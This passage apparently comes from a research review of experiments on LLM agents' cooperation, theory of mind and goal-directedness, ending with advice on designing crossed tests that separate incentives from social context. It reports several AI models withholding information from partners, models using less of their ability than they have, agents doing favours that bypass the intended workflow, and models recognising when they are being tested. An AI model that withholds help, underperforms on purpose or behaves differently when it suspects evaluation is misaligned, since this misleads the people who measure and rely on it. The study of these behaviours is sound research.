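Several of these results don't fit the explanation that the three OpenAI models could do the work but wouldn't cooperate. The oddest is o3-mini's drop from 50% of the ceiling to 17% when the system made its requests for it. Automating a task that an agent might do badly should leave the group's result the same or better. If o3-mini's problem were unwillingness to share, it should have been just as severe without automation, but in that condition o3-mini answered 95% of the requests it received.

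A more detailed breakdown suggests what went wrong by giving the share of requests that the agents answered truthfully and the share of ready tasks that they submitted.

| Model | Requests answered, no automation | Requests answered, requests automated | Ready tasks submitted, no automation | Ready tasks submitted, requests automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **o3** | 60% | 62% | 45% | 43% |
| **o3-mini** | 95% | 77% | 95% | 61% |
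| **GPT-5-mini** | 45% | 65% | 95% | 71% |

With automated requests, o3-mini left 39% of its finished tasks unsubmitted. Withholding can't explain this, because submitting a task needs no help and earns the agent $10,000. When the system answered the requests instead, all three models submitted practically every finished task. The models seem to have lost track of their own work when they had many requests to handle.

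Automation probably made that burden heavier. If the pieces start out evenly divided, an agent has 10 of the 100 and lacks about 3.6 of the 4 pieces for each task. The system therefore sends each agent about seven requests in the first round. In later rounds, it requests anything still missing again from every agent that holds it, so an agent that falls behind will face more and more requests. This condition therefore tests both whether an agent can handle many requests and whether it is willing to share.

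A low total also makes the agents seem to have withheld more than they did. Suppose an agent lacks all four pieces for a task, and each request has a 65% chance of getting an answer. The agent then gets all four pieces on the first attempt only 0.65⁴ ≈ 18% of the time. Repeated requests reduce this effect, but a group can still finish few tasks when its members answer most requests.

The notes are also evidence against deliberate withholding by o3-mini, and there is little sign that it was bargaining. Only 0.1% of its notes contained the phrases common in o3's notes, although the o3-mini groups in that analysis completed just 27 tasks on average. However, a phrase search can miss an agent that withholds without mentioning it, and a model's notes may not reflect what produced its choice.

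GPT-5-mini is hard to classify. Yadav and colleagues list it among the models that fail to cooperate, but later use it as an example of a model limited by competence, because the protocol helped it more than the bonus did. Neither remedy can show which description is right. The protocol tells agents to answer requests and explains how to finish tasks, so it could help either an unwilling agent or a disorganised one. The bonus changes the payoff, but it also shows agents that the designers want them to share.

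The evidence of withholding is much stronger for o3, but withholding doesn't fully explain its results. If o3 had held back only because sharing earned nothing, paying it for every piece it shared should have removed the shortfall. With this bonus, o3 still reached only about half the ceiling. It passed up money by leaving 31% of requests unanswered and 23% of its ready tasks unsubmitted.

An agent that withholds information may also have misunderstood the rules. One o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". Senders do keep a copy, but the standard prompt in Yadav and colleagues' paper doesn't mention this, and tells agents to use the send action to "transfer" information. An agent could discover that it keeps a copy by checking its own list after sending a piece. Until then, it may have believed that sharing a piece meant losing it.

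The hidden-scoreboard condition has a similar problem. Yadav and colleagues suggest that comparison with others made some models competitive. But when they hid the scoreboard, they also removed the public system messages and the agents' record of their earlier thoughts, which shortened the prompts. A model that was struggling with too much text would improve from the shorter prompts alone.

A cleaner test of willingness would automate submissions as well as requests, tell the agents that they keep what they send, and vary how many requests arrive at once. An agent is overloaded if it answers two requests but not twenty, and unwilling if it refuses even one while knowing that it would lose nothing by answering.

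LLM agents, including reasoning models, have no fixed tendency to refuse help. *CoopEval* (2026) found that some models without extended reasoning also fail to cooperate in social dilemmas. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), however, agents carried out about 70% of favours and openly refused only 4%, even though the favours bypassed the intended workflow. Helping is therefore not always the right choice.

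### Having an ability and using it

An agent can also perform below its ability when working alone. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) measured this with simulated building blocks in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its available resources and abilities towards a goal. This differs from task performance, because a weak model that makes full use of its abilities is fully goal-directed even if the result is poor.

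In one task, the model must build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It doesn't know the blocks' heights, but it can measure them as often as it likes. Each measurement is off by about 10%, so several measurements of a block give a better estimate than one. Everitt and colleagues first gave each model the separate job of estimating one block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated which blocks the model would choose if it estimated heights equally well while building a tower, and compared that tower with the one it actually built:

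goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of ability − random result)

For example, suppose two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average, and a model would build one of 18 cm if it measured as well as it can. If it builds one of 17 cm, its score is (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67. A score of 1 means the model used its full ability.

Most of the eight models fell short of 1 on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when it had to build something afterwards than when it only had to estimate height. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. It had evidently identified what the task required. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but left it well below its ability.

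This is another reason to doubt that unwillingness to cooperate explains all of the shortfall in Yadav's experiment. The models in the block tasks neglected part of a larger job even though they had no partner to outdo and no information to trade. Everitt and colleagues found that the longer text of the larger task didn't explain the drop. They mention that training may have taught the models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with careful measurement.

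The method could also be useful in social settings. An experimenter could test how well an agent answers requests when it has nothing else to do, and how well it submits tasks on its own, and then predict how a group of such agents should perform. The gap between the prediction and the result would show how much ability went unused, though not why. A large gap isn't always a fault. Everitt and colleagues point out that many ethical principles require an agent to hold back when pursuing a goal, for instance by making money without committing fraud.

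### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

To live up to its abilities, an agent has to apply what it knows about others. Many tests of theory of mind measure only whether it can say what another person believes or will do next. In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) call this ability to predict others *literal* theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to others by responding rationally to their behaviour *functional* theory of mind. People who can predict others can usually adapt to them too, just as someone who expects rain will take an umbrella. But language models can make a correct prediction when asked for one and then act as if they hadn't. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this the "knowing-doing gap".

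Riemer and colleagues had models play rock, paper, scissors for 100 rounds against a partner that always made the same move. Against constant rock, for example, the model only has to keep playing paper. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measured *regret*, the difference between the best possible score and the model's score. A player that chooses at random scores 0 on average, so its average regret is 1 per round.

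| Player | Partner's moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2 70B** | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| **Mixtral 8x7B** | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| **Simple learning program** | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama 2 correctly predicted its opponent's move almost every time but did barely better than chance. It played the three moves about equally often, which is the game's Nash equilibrium. That strategy protects a player from a clever opponent but gives no advantage against one that always plays the same move.

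These are old models, but a better one, Llama 3 70B, had the same problem in a milder form. Even when the prompt revealed the partner's actual next move, its regret was 0.24 per round, about three times that of the learning program. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, when the prompt included the partner's move, Llama 3 did much better if the researchers removed either the history of play or the payoff table. Too much text seems to have hurt its play, as it may have hurt the performance of the agents with full inboxes.

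A model can also play well against a partner whose moves it predicts poorly. Riemer and colleagues tested a smaller reasoning model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Against a partner that always played the same move in rock, paper, scissors, it had a regret of only 0.07, although it predicted just 64% of the partner's moves when asked. A test of prediction alone would therefore have underrated its play against this partner. It did far worse against a partner whose moves depended on the model's own, with a regret of 0.91.

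Regret isn't a neutral measure of adaptation in every game. Against a partner that always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, the best response is to defect every time, so a player that returns the cooperation has high regret. The player may have understood its partner perfectly and chosen not to exploit it. Rock, paper, scissors avoids this problem because players aren't expected to let their opponents win.

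A coordination game also avoids this problem, and it gives the partner something to gain. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) used the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to make the same choice but prefer different options.

| | Other chooses football | Other chooses ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Choose ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

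People who play this game repeatedly often take turns. Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4, a model from 2023, with a program that alternated between the options, starting with football, which GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 chose football every time, so the players met in only half the rounds. GPT-4 averaged 5 points a round, when taking turns would have earned it 8.5, so selfishness can't explain the result.

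GPT-4 could predict the pattern in its partner's moves. When the researchers asked it for the partner's next move during the game, it was right from round 5 onwards. When it observed the same game between two other players, it was right from round 3. It still didn't take turns when the researchers changed the labels, cover stories or payoffs. Asking it to predict the partner's move before choosing its own did help. In the first released version of the study (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 then took turns from round 6. The same prompt improved its coordination with human players.

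GPT-4's behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma is harder to interpret. It never cooperated again with a partner that had defected once, even when told that the partner would cooperate from then on. Constant defection also earned it the most points, since the number of rounds was fixed and known, so GPT-4 may have been either unforgiving or calculating correctly. It did resume cooperating when told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, which suggests that it could take an excuse into account.

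Asking for a prediction first doesn't fix the problem in general. When Riemer and colleagues tried it with other models, a large gap remained. Later models vary considerably in how well they coordinate with copies of themselves. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly in the repeated Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4o did moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B hardly coordinated at all. But two copies may simply share the same habits, so pairing them is a weaker test of adaptation than pairing a model with a partner that has its own pattern.

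*DialToM* (2026) applies the distinction between literal and functional theory of mind to conversation, with separate tasks about what has already happened in a dialogue and what is likely to follow. Working out what is likely to follow is still closer to prediction than to taking part in the conversation.

### The same gap in newer models

Models from 2026 can also identify which choice pays better without acting on it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3-235B in a game about avoiding a shared disaster. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute to a pool over ten rounds. If the pool doesn't reach 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p.

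A group that splits the cost equally pays 20 each and keeps the other 20. A group that pays nothing keeps 40 each with probability 1 − p, an average of 36 if p is 0.1 and 4 if p is 0.9. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which plan pays more and changed their answer as the risk changed, but they kept contributing about the same amount.

Huynh and colleagues also placed one model among five programs that never contribute. The model has only 40 units to give, so the pool can't reach 120 and anything the model contributes is wasted. The best response is to contribute nothing, but every model contributed something. Generosity doesn't explain this, since the contributions help nobody.

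The prompt may partly explain this, because it said that the group "must" reach the target and never stated the player's goal. A model could reasonably take that as an instruction to contribute. When the researchers used neutral wording and added that only the player's own cash mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to paying its fair share at high risk. The other models may have misread their goal in the original prompt, but that can't fully explain why they failed to adapt.

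### Adjusting when told and unprompted

A model may also know how to treat someone but fail to do so until a prompt tells it to. In *Know Your Place*, Tian, Xing and colleagues (2026) looked for this gap in Chinese conversation with a test called C-ISA. They produced 4,000 messages by rewriting each of 500 neutral questions in the voices of eight characters, who differ in power, emotional intensity and expertise. For instance, a complaint about a faulty purchase might come from a panicking novice, an angry boss or a polite academic.

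Each model answered every message twice. In the *implicit* condition, it received only the message and had to work out from the wording whom it was dealing with. In the *explicit* condition, a system prompt also described the character and how to respond. Gemini 3 Pro then scored the answers for social appropriateness from 1 to 5. The table gives average scores for four of the models, first without the description and then with it.

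| Model | Angry boss | Panicking novice | Stern interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 1.6 → 3.5 | 2.1 → 4.2 | 2.0 → 2.1 |
| **Qwen2.5-72B** | 1.5 → 4.0 | 2.3 → 4.6 | 2.0 → 2.0 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 1.8 → 4.0 | 3.4 → 4.9 | 3.2 → 4.8 |
| **Kimi-K2** | 1.9 → 5.0 | 4.3 → 5.0 | 4.8 → 5.0 |

Tian and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary social skill but don't use it spontaneously, a failure they call "social agnosia". The scores for the angry boss fit that conclusion, but GPT-4o's and Qwen2.5's scores for the interviewer hardly improved when the models were told what to do, which looks more like a lack of ability. Kimi-K2 scored above 4 for six of the eight characters without any description, so the failure isn't universal.

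The models also adjusted more without prompting than the conclusion implies. Kimi-K2's unprompted answers averaged 522 tokens (words or parts of words) overall, but only 84 for a curt boss who wanted results and no explanations. GPT-4o's averaged 246 overall and 116 for the boss. Both models' answers became even shorter with the explicit prompt. The models had apparently detected the boss's impatience but didn't adjust as much as the scoring required.

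Whether the models should have gone further is debatable. To score well with the angry boss, an answer had to apologise unconditionally, offer a refund or compensation, and leave out any explanation of the cause, however calm. The boss's anger is a good reason to be brief, but it doesn't put the model at fault or make the cause irrelevant. Some low scores may therefore reflect a reasonable refusal to grovel, and some high ones sycophancy.

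The explicit prompt also tells the model both who is speaking and how to answer. A model could improve because it had missed the cues, because it had noticed them but didn't know what the scoring called for, or because it had preferred a different response until instructed otherwise. A third condition could separate these possibilities by telling the model only that the speaker is an angry boss. If that alone raised the score, the model had probably missed or ignored the cues in the message. If the score rose only when the prompt also described how to answer, the model was following instructions about style, and the test would provide little evidence about its sensitivity to other people.

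## How to design a test that separates incentives from social context

Suppose an agent gives up a meeting room to a colleague but competes with a rival firm for it. The agent may be cooperating because it expects to share rooms with her for years, or because she is a colleague. To find out which, an experimenter needs to test two cases that are rare in real offices, a colleague the agent will never deal with again and a rival it will meet every week.

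*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to psychological research on language models, describes a study of culture in which researchers wrote prompts in Chinese for simulated Chinese participants and in English for simulated Americans. Any difference in the answers could have come from the culture or the language. The researchers could have separated the two by also prompting the simulated Chinese participants in English and the simulated Americans in Chinese. Experimenters call this crossing two factors, and the same method can separate incentives from social context.

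### Four cells

The simplest design crosses two incentive structures with two social contexts, which gives four cells. For the incentives, an experimenter could use two of the games in *Same Game, Different Story* (2026), a proposed benchmark for LLM agents. The agent's own payoff comes first in each entry.

| | Dilemma | Game where cooperating pays |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 5, 5 | 10, 10 |
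| **Agent cooperates, other defects** | 2, 10 | 3, 5 |
| **Agent defects, other cooperates** | 10, 2 | 5, 3 |
| **Both defect** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

The agent earns more by defecting in the dilemma and by cooperating in the second game, whatever the other player does. An agent that cares only about its own points should therefore always defect in a single round of the dilemma and always cooperate in the second game. The two contexts can differ by one sentence, which describes the other player as a stranger or a friend.

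The same agent plays in all four cells, with the same model version, settings and instructions. Each run starts a new conversation so that one choice can't influence the next. Each cell needs many runs because a model's output usually has some randomness, so the agent may cooperate in one run and defect in the next. Each story also needs several wordings, since a hundred runs of one prompt only show how the model responds to that prompt.

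### Measuring the effects

Suppose an agent cooperates at the following rates. The numbers are invented.

| | Stranger | Friend |
|---|---|---|
| **Dilemma** | 20% | 60% |
| **Cooperating pays** | 90% | 95% |

The *incentive effect* is how much cooperation rises when it starts to pay, averaged over the two contexts:

[(90 − 20) + (95 − 60)] ÷ 2 = 52.5 points.

The *context effect* is how much it rises when the stranger becomes a friend, averaged over the two games:

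[(60 − 20) + (95 − 90)] ÷ 2 = 22.5 points.

The *interaction* is the difference between the context effects in the two games:

(60 − 20) − (95 − 90) = 35 points.

This agent responds to both incentives and friendship, and friendship matters much more when cooperating is against its interest. But the agent already cooperates with 90% of strangers when cooperating is in its interest, so friendship could add at most 10 percentage points in that game. Because friendship adds 40 points in the dilemma, the interaction would have been at least 30 points however the agent treated friends in the other game. Comparing odds avoids this ceiling. Friendship multiplies the odds of cooperating by 6 in the dilemma (from 20:80 to 60:40) and by about 2 in the other game (from 90:10 to 95:5), so the interaction remains but looks smaller.

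An interaction is also harder to measure than the incentive and context effects. With 100 independent runs per cell, the 95% margin of error here would be about 14 points for the interaction and 7 points for the other two. With 30 runs per cell, the interaction could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 61 points. In a repeated game, the ten rounds of one run count as a single observation, because later moves depend on earlier ones.

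Two extreme agents show what the measures can pick out.

| | Dilemma, stranger | Dilemma, friend | Pays, stranger | Pays, friend | Incentive effect | Context effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Invented agent** | 20 | 60 | 90 | 95 | 52.5 | 22.5 | 35 |
| **Payoff-maximiser** | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| **Story-follower** | 20 | 90 | 20 | 90 | 0 | 70 | 0 |

The story-follower treats friends well in the dilemma, but in the second game it refuses to cooperate with 80% of strangers when cooperating would leave both players better off. An experimenter who ran only the dilemma would miss this and might think the story-follower is the most considerate of the three.

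The payoff-maximiser's results don't prove that it understood the games. A strictly dominant action always includes the agent's largest payoff, so an agent that simply picked the action with the biggest number would get the same results. The snowdrift game in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) can distinguish the two. In that game, defecting alone earns 5, mutual cooperation 3, cooperating alone 1 and mutual defection 0. If the agent knows that the other player has already defected, a payoff-maximiser would cooperate to earn 1 instead of 0, while an agent that picks the biggest number would defect because of the 5.

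### Changes that should make no difference

Some changes to a prompt don't change the game, so they can serve as controls. For example, if defecting against a cooperator earns 10 and cooperating earns 5, an experimenter can multiply every payoff by ten, making them 100 and 50. Every comparison between payoffs comes out as before, so the best responses and equilibria stay the same. Renaming the actions or listing them in a different order doesn't change the game either.

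In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied the payoffs of a repeated prisoner's dilemma by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000, and ran every combination of factor, model, language and persona equally often. Most changes to a prompt could give a model some reason to act differently, so it is hard to say how large a response is too large. Game theory predicts that rescaling will have no effect, but it changed the behavior of all five models.

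Han and colleagues point out that the prediction assumes the agent cares only about the stated payoffs and does not react to how the numbers look. Suppose an agent counts letting down a friend as a loss of 3 points, whatever the stakes. In the dilemma above, it would exploit a cooperating friend to gain 5 points, but not to gain half a point after all payoffs are divided by ten. That is a sensible response to rescaling, but it is much harder to think of a good reason to respond to the order of the options.

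*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested two changes to the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma. Multiplying all the payoffs made no qualitative difference, but increasing what a cooperator gives its partner, without changing what the cooperator gives up, made the models more willing to cooperate. Defecting still earned more, so the second change gave a selfish agent no reason to respond, though it did give one to an agent that cares at all about its partner's points.

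Researchers often skip the simplest controls. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, the cooperative option was always called A and always came first, which the paper acknowledges as an unresolved problem. A model biased towards answering "A" would look cooperative. If the bias raises cooperation equally in every cell, it doesn't change the differences between cells, but it still inflates the cooperation rates. Swapping the labels and the order in half of the runs controls for this bias. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) took a similar precaution by renaming the moves in rock, paper, scissors, because earlier work had found that models choose some of the usual names more often than others, and choose "1" more often than "2" or "3".

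Social cues also leave the payoffs unchanged, but researchers disagree about how a good agent should respond to them. *Same Game, Different Story* calls an agent robust if it acts the same way under every change that preserves the payoffs, and it compares a business setting with sharing among friends. An agent therefore scores lower if it treats friends better. This is a reasonable way to test whether payoffs alone drive an agent's choices, but a test of social sensitivity has to treat friendship differently from a change of labels.

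| Change | Payoff-maximiser | Socially sensitive agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Reverse or rename the options** | No change | No change |
| **Multiply all payoffs by ten** | No change | Little or no change |
| **Make the partner a friend** | No change | Cooperates more |
| **Have the agent promise to cooperate** | No change | Cooperates more |
| **Have the partner release it from the promise** | No change | Goes back to its earlier rate |

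The controls also show how seriously to take a context effect. If reversing the options moves cooperation by 20 points, a friendship effect of 22.5 points is weak evidence that the agent is sensitive to friendship.

### Incentives hidden in a friendship

Calling the other player a "friend" leaves the payoff table unchanged but suggests that the two players will meet again and that the friend may find out what the agent did. A selfish agent that draws these conclusions will cooperate with friends in the dilemma, and an experimenter could mistake its self-interest for loyalty.

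Survey researchers have the same problem. *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) gives the example of a survey that describes a country as "a democracy" to half of its respondents. Those respondents also become more likely to think the country is in Europe, so their answers may have nothing to do with democracy. Dafoe and colleagues found that only 14% of the scenario-based experiments they reviewed showed any awareness of this problem. They recommend placebo tests, which ask about things the change in description should not affect. For LLM agents, the experimenter could show the same prompt to a separate copy of the model and ask how likely the players are to meet again. If the model gives a higher likelihood when the players are described as friends, the label has changed the incentives as the model understands them.

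Language models do make inferences of this kind. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) had GPT-4o mini play a shopper who sees one of 40 products at a price between zero and twice the usual one. When they asked it to fill in missing details, it gave higher past prices and higher competitor prices for products that were priced higher. As the price rose, the model's purchases first increased and then fell, whereas about a thousand real people bought less. Stating the competitor's price in the prompt created a new distortion, in which the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competing drink and never when it cost more.

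The obvious way to block hidden incentives is to rule them out in the prompt. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) told players, "You will not interact with this participant again." *SODE* (2026), a study of social dynamics among LLM agents, had rules that kept partners anonymous, so agents couldn't connect them with earlier matches. A test involving friends needs more careful wording, because the agent has to know that its partner is a friend. The prompt can say that this is the only game they will play, and that neither the friend nor anyone else will ever learn what the agent chose.

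An agent told that no one will find out what it did may not act as if it believed this. *Super-additive cooperation* describes a hypothesis that people treat even a single encounter as the possible start of a long relationship, because for our ancestors, being needlessly nice to a stranger was a much smaller mistake than ruining their own reputation. *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* reports that people donate less when there are stronger signs that their choice is private, which suggests that a bare assurance of anonymity doesn't fully convince them. A model trained on what people write may have picked up the same caution. The Coca-Cola result raises the opposite worry, that telling an agent it will never be found out draws its attention to the chance to cheat.

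An experimenter can estimate how much an agent's suspicion that it will meet the other player again affects cooperation by making future dealings a third factor. Suppose that telling the agent it will play a stranger ten more times raises cooperation from 20% to 25%. A faint suspicion of meeting again then probably wouldn't explain a rise to 60% for friends, unless the agent values future dealings with friends far more. Running the friend conditions with and without the ten extra games would test that exception.

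A social label can also change what the agent expects its partner to do. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), people contributed more to a repeated game when it was called "Wall Street" than when it was called "Community". The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for what players expected of each other. An agent that cooperates only with likely cooperators might favour friends just because it expects them to cooperate. A test can rule this out by letting the agent move second, after it has seen its partner's choice.

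Dafoe and colleagues also suggest writing a random event into the story. The prompt could explain that a coin toss decided which pairs had to exchange promises, so a promise doesn't suggest that a partner is unusually trustworthy. This works less well for friendship. Even if two people became friends only because a coin toss put them in the same office, they can still expect to see each other again.

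### Faults in prompts and games

Many published experiments have other faults. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), in a version from September 2026, checked 576 social simulations with LLM agents, from 350 papers, against six principles of good design. It found that 91.1% broke at least one and only 14 clearly satisfied all six. Some principles, such as comparing results with real human data, matter only for claims about human society. Two matter for any test of an agent's own conduct: the prompt shouldn't dictate the result, and the agent shouldn't know what the experiment is about.

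Six language models judged that 50.6% of the prompts steered agents more than necessary. The models agreed only moderately with human judges, but some prompts clearly did steer agents too much. In one study of fake news, the prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, and the study then reported that false beliefs spread among them as they do among people. Without that instruction, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%.

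In game experiments, the most common design fault is telling the agent to maximise its points. The prompt in *The Memory Curse* (2026), for example, gave each agent the goal "to maximize your total payoff in the long run". An agent that exploits a friend under such a prompt may only be following instructions. If the experimenter leaves the goal out, the model may guess one, so it is safer to run the whole design both with and without the goal sentence. Small errors in that sentence also matter. The Arabic and Chinese prompts that Han and colleagues inherited from an earlier study listed penalties but asked the agent to maximise a reward. An agent that took this as an instruction to collect the biggest numbers would always choose the option that counted as cooperation. Han and colleagues therefore treat their five languages as five different prompts rather than translations of one.

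Agents may also misunderstand the rules. Huynh and colleagues asked their models 3,600 questions about the rules of the disaster game, and the models answered every one correctly. But the answers were numbers printed in the prompt, so the models only had to find them. A better test would ask which choice earns more if the other player defects. The question should go to a separate copy of the model, because working out the answer could change how the agent plays.

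Unreadable replies can also be mistaken for choices. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) counted a reply as a defection if it was still unreadable after one retry. Under this rule, if a story about friends makes a model ramble until its replies are unreadable, its measured cooperation rate will fall even though it never chose to defect. The experimenter should therefore report unreadable replies separately for each cell.

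Sometimes the experimenter's program doesn't match the rules described to the agents. In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) ran 540 agents in groups of four that drew materials from a shared stock. In one condition, an agent had to draw at least 13.75 units per period on average to avoid bankruptcy. Thirteen of the 60 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents in that condition drew too little and went bankrupt, apparently to protect the stock. But the program granted every request in full, whatever the others had taken, so their restraint helped nobody. Downes and colleagues admit that their environment contained no real dilemma. The agents seem to have responded to the dilemma described to them rather than the program's actual payoffs. Testing the program beforehand with simple scripts, such as one that always takes the maximum, would reveal this kind of error.

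A model may also know the game from its training data, which contain many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma and its "rational" answer. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) argues that agents that settle on a shared convention may just be reproducing what the models have read about such groups, and suggests inventing a completely new game. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends games with several equally good options, because a model can't learn from its training data which one the group should adopt. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models reason about the repeated prisoner's dilemma instead of reciting answers, partly because they adapt to unpredictable opponents they can't have met before. The crossed design can also help detect recitation, because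 if the two games look alike and only the payoffs differ, a model that recites "defect" will defect even where cooperating scores higher.

Familiar games also make it easy for a model to recognise an experiment. In the *PIMMUR* audit, six models from 2026 read the instructions of each simulation and tried to infer its purpose. They succeeded in 65.2% of cases overall and about 84% for strategic games and social dilemmas. Earlier models succeeded in 50.8% of cases in a smaller pilot study, so the problem is probably growing. A model that can recognise an experiment when asked may not behave differently because of it. But in one simulation of friendships and enmities, agents cited the psychological theory under test while deciding whom to befriend. After a redesign hid the purpose and the explicit labels, the share of relationships that fitted the theory fell from 61% to 34%. The redesign also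 required agents to work out from conversation who was friends with whom, which may account for some of the drop.

A test that looks like ordinary work is harder for a model to recognise as a test. For example, an agent that manages a calendar could receive a message asking it to release a room booking, with no mention of players or points. The experimenter can then ask another copy of the model what the task is for, and drop the versions it identifies as tests.

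Gui and Toubia instead recommend explaining the experiment to the model. Telling models that the price was chosen at random, and from what range, reduced prediction errors by between 1% and more than 60%. Their advice suits their goal of using a model to predict what a customer would do. If the question is what the agent itself would do, explaining the design just reveals to the agent that it is in a test.

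### How much a bullet point can matter

Even a prompt without these faults can give a result that depends on its layout. Ye and colleagues had two copies of the same model play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs per condition, and described the same strategic persona in plain prose, in a bullet list or in a table. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose version and 23.0% with the bullet list. The researchers also varied how the prompt described the game and displayed earlier rounds. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation that each kind of change produced, in percentage points.

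| | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Format of the persona** | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| **Description of the game** | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| **Display of earlier rounds** | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

The persona's wording differed slightly between formats. The prose version described a participant "focused on maximizing your long-term payoff", while the bullet list made this a command and added another at the end, to stay strategic and competitive. These stronger instructions may explain some of the 75-point difference. Even so, few researchers would have expected such a small edit to turn a nearly perfect cooperator into one that mostly defects.

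The crossed design uses the same format in all four cells, so the format can't by itself create a difference between friends and strangers, but it can hide one. If an agent already cooperates with 98% of strangers in the dilemma, friendship can add at most 2 percentage points, whereas at 23% it could add 77. An experimenter should therefore repeat all four cells in several formats and check whether the effects of incentives and social context persist, not just the cooperation rates.

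Pairing each model with a copy of itself made the results less stable for three of the four models. Changing from prose to bullets moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against simple programs such as tit for tat, and by 75 points against a copy. The copy reads the same bullets and also becomes less cooperative, and each then responds to the other. DeepSeek-V3.2 was steadier with a copy. A test can use programs with fixed rules to measure the agent's own response, and other models to check whether the result holds in a mixed group.

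An agent may also treat a copy of itself differently from other partners. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, models became more willing to cooperate when they were shown a higher score for their partner's similarity to them. If an agent suspects that it is playing a copy, it may cooperate for that reason. Repeated runs also measure one model's behavior more precisely, but sixty runs of the same model are not a sample of sixty different agents.

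Nobody can check every possible variation. An earlier paper from Ye's group, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), proposes matching the amount of checking to the claim. An exploratory result needs only enough checks to show that it doesn't come from a single prompt, random seed or model. A claim about why agents cooperate needs much more, and advice to policymakers needs the most. For claims about cooperation, the group would first vary the persona's format and the description of the game, then how earlier rounds are displayed, because the first two affect an agent's strategy more directly.

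### Three standards of success

The crossed design measures what an agent responds to, but it doesn't determine how the agent should respond. Researchers judge agents by the payoff they earn, by how closely they resemble people, or by a stated norm. The choice of standard can change which agent ranks highest.

Suppose the norm is to cooperate with friends always, and with strangers only when cooperating gives the agent a higher payoff. The ideal rates are then 0, 100, 100 and 100, in the order of the earlier table of three agents. Under the payoff standard, they are 0, 0, 100 and 100. For the human standard, suppose people cooperated at rates of 40, 70, 90 and 95, which are also invented. The table shows each agent's average distance from the ideal across the four cells, so lower is better.

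| | Payoff | Human behaviour | Stated norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Invented agent** | 24 | 8 | 19 |
| **Payoff-maximiser** | 0 | 31 | 25 |
| **Story-follower** | 50 | 29 | 30 |

The payoff standard is easiest to apply in a single round, where one action is clearly better. In a repeated game, the experimenter first has to specify how the partner plays. The standard also counts every favour to a friend in the dilemma as a mistake, which assumes an answer to the question the test is meant to explore.

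The human standard requires data from people who faced the same four cells. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) applied it alongside game theory, comparing six models with human players in the prisoner's dilemma and rock, paper, scissors. Matching the human average isn't enough, because a cooperation rate of 60% could mean that six people in ten always cooperate or that everyone cooperates six times in ten. In the experiment by Downes and colleagues, at least 92% of the agents from each model followed the same type of strategy and none was a free rider, whereas about 30% of people were free riders in a well-known experiment with a different game. Hullman (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, considers when simulated participants can stand in for real ones, which depends on how well the models approximate the population of interest. Behaving like people is also an odd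 goal for an office assistant, since people sometimes cheat their friends.

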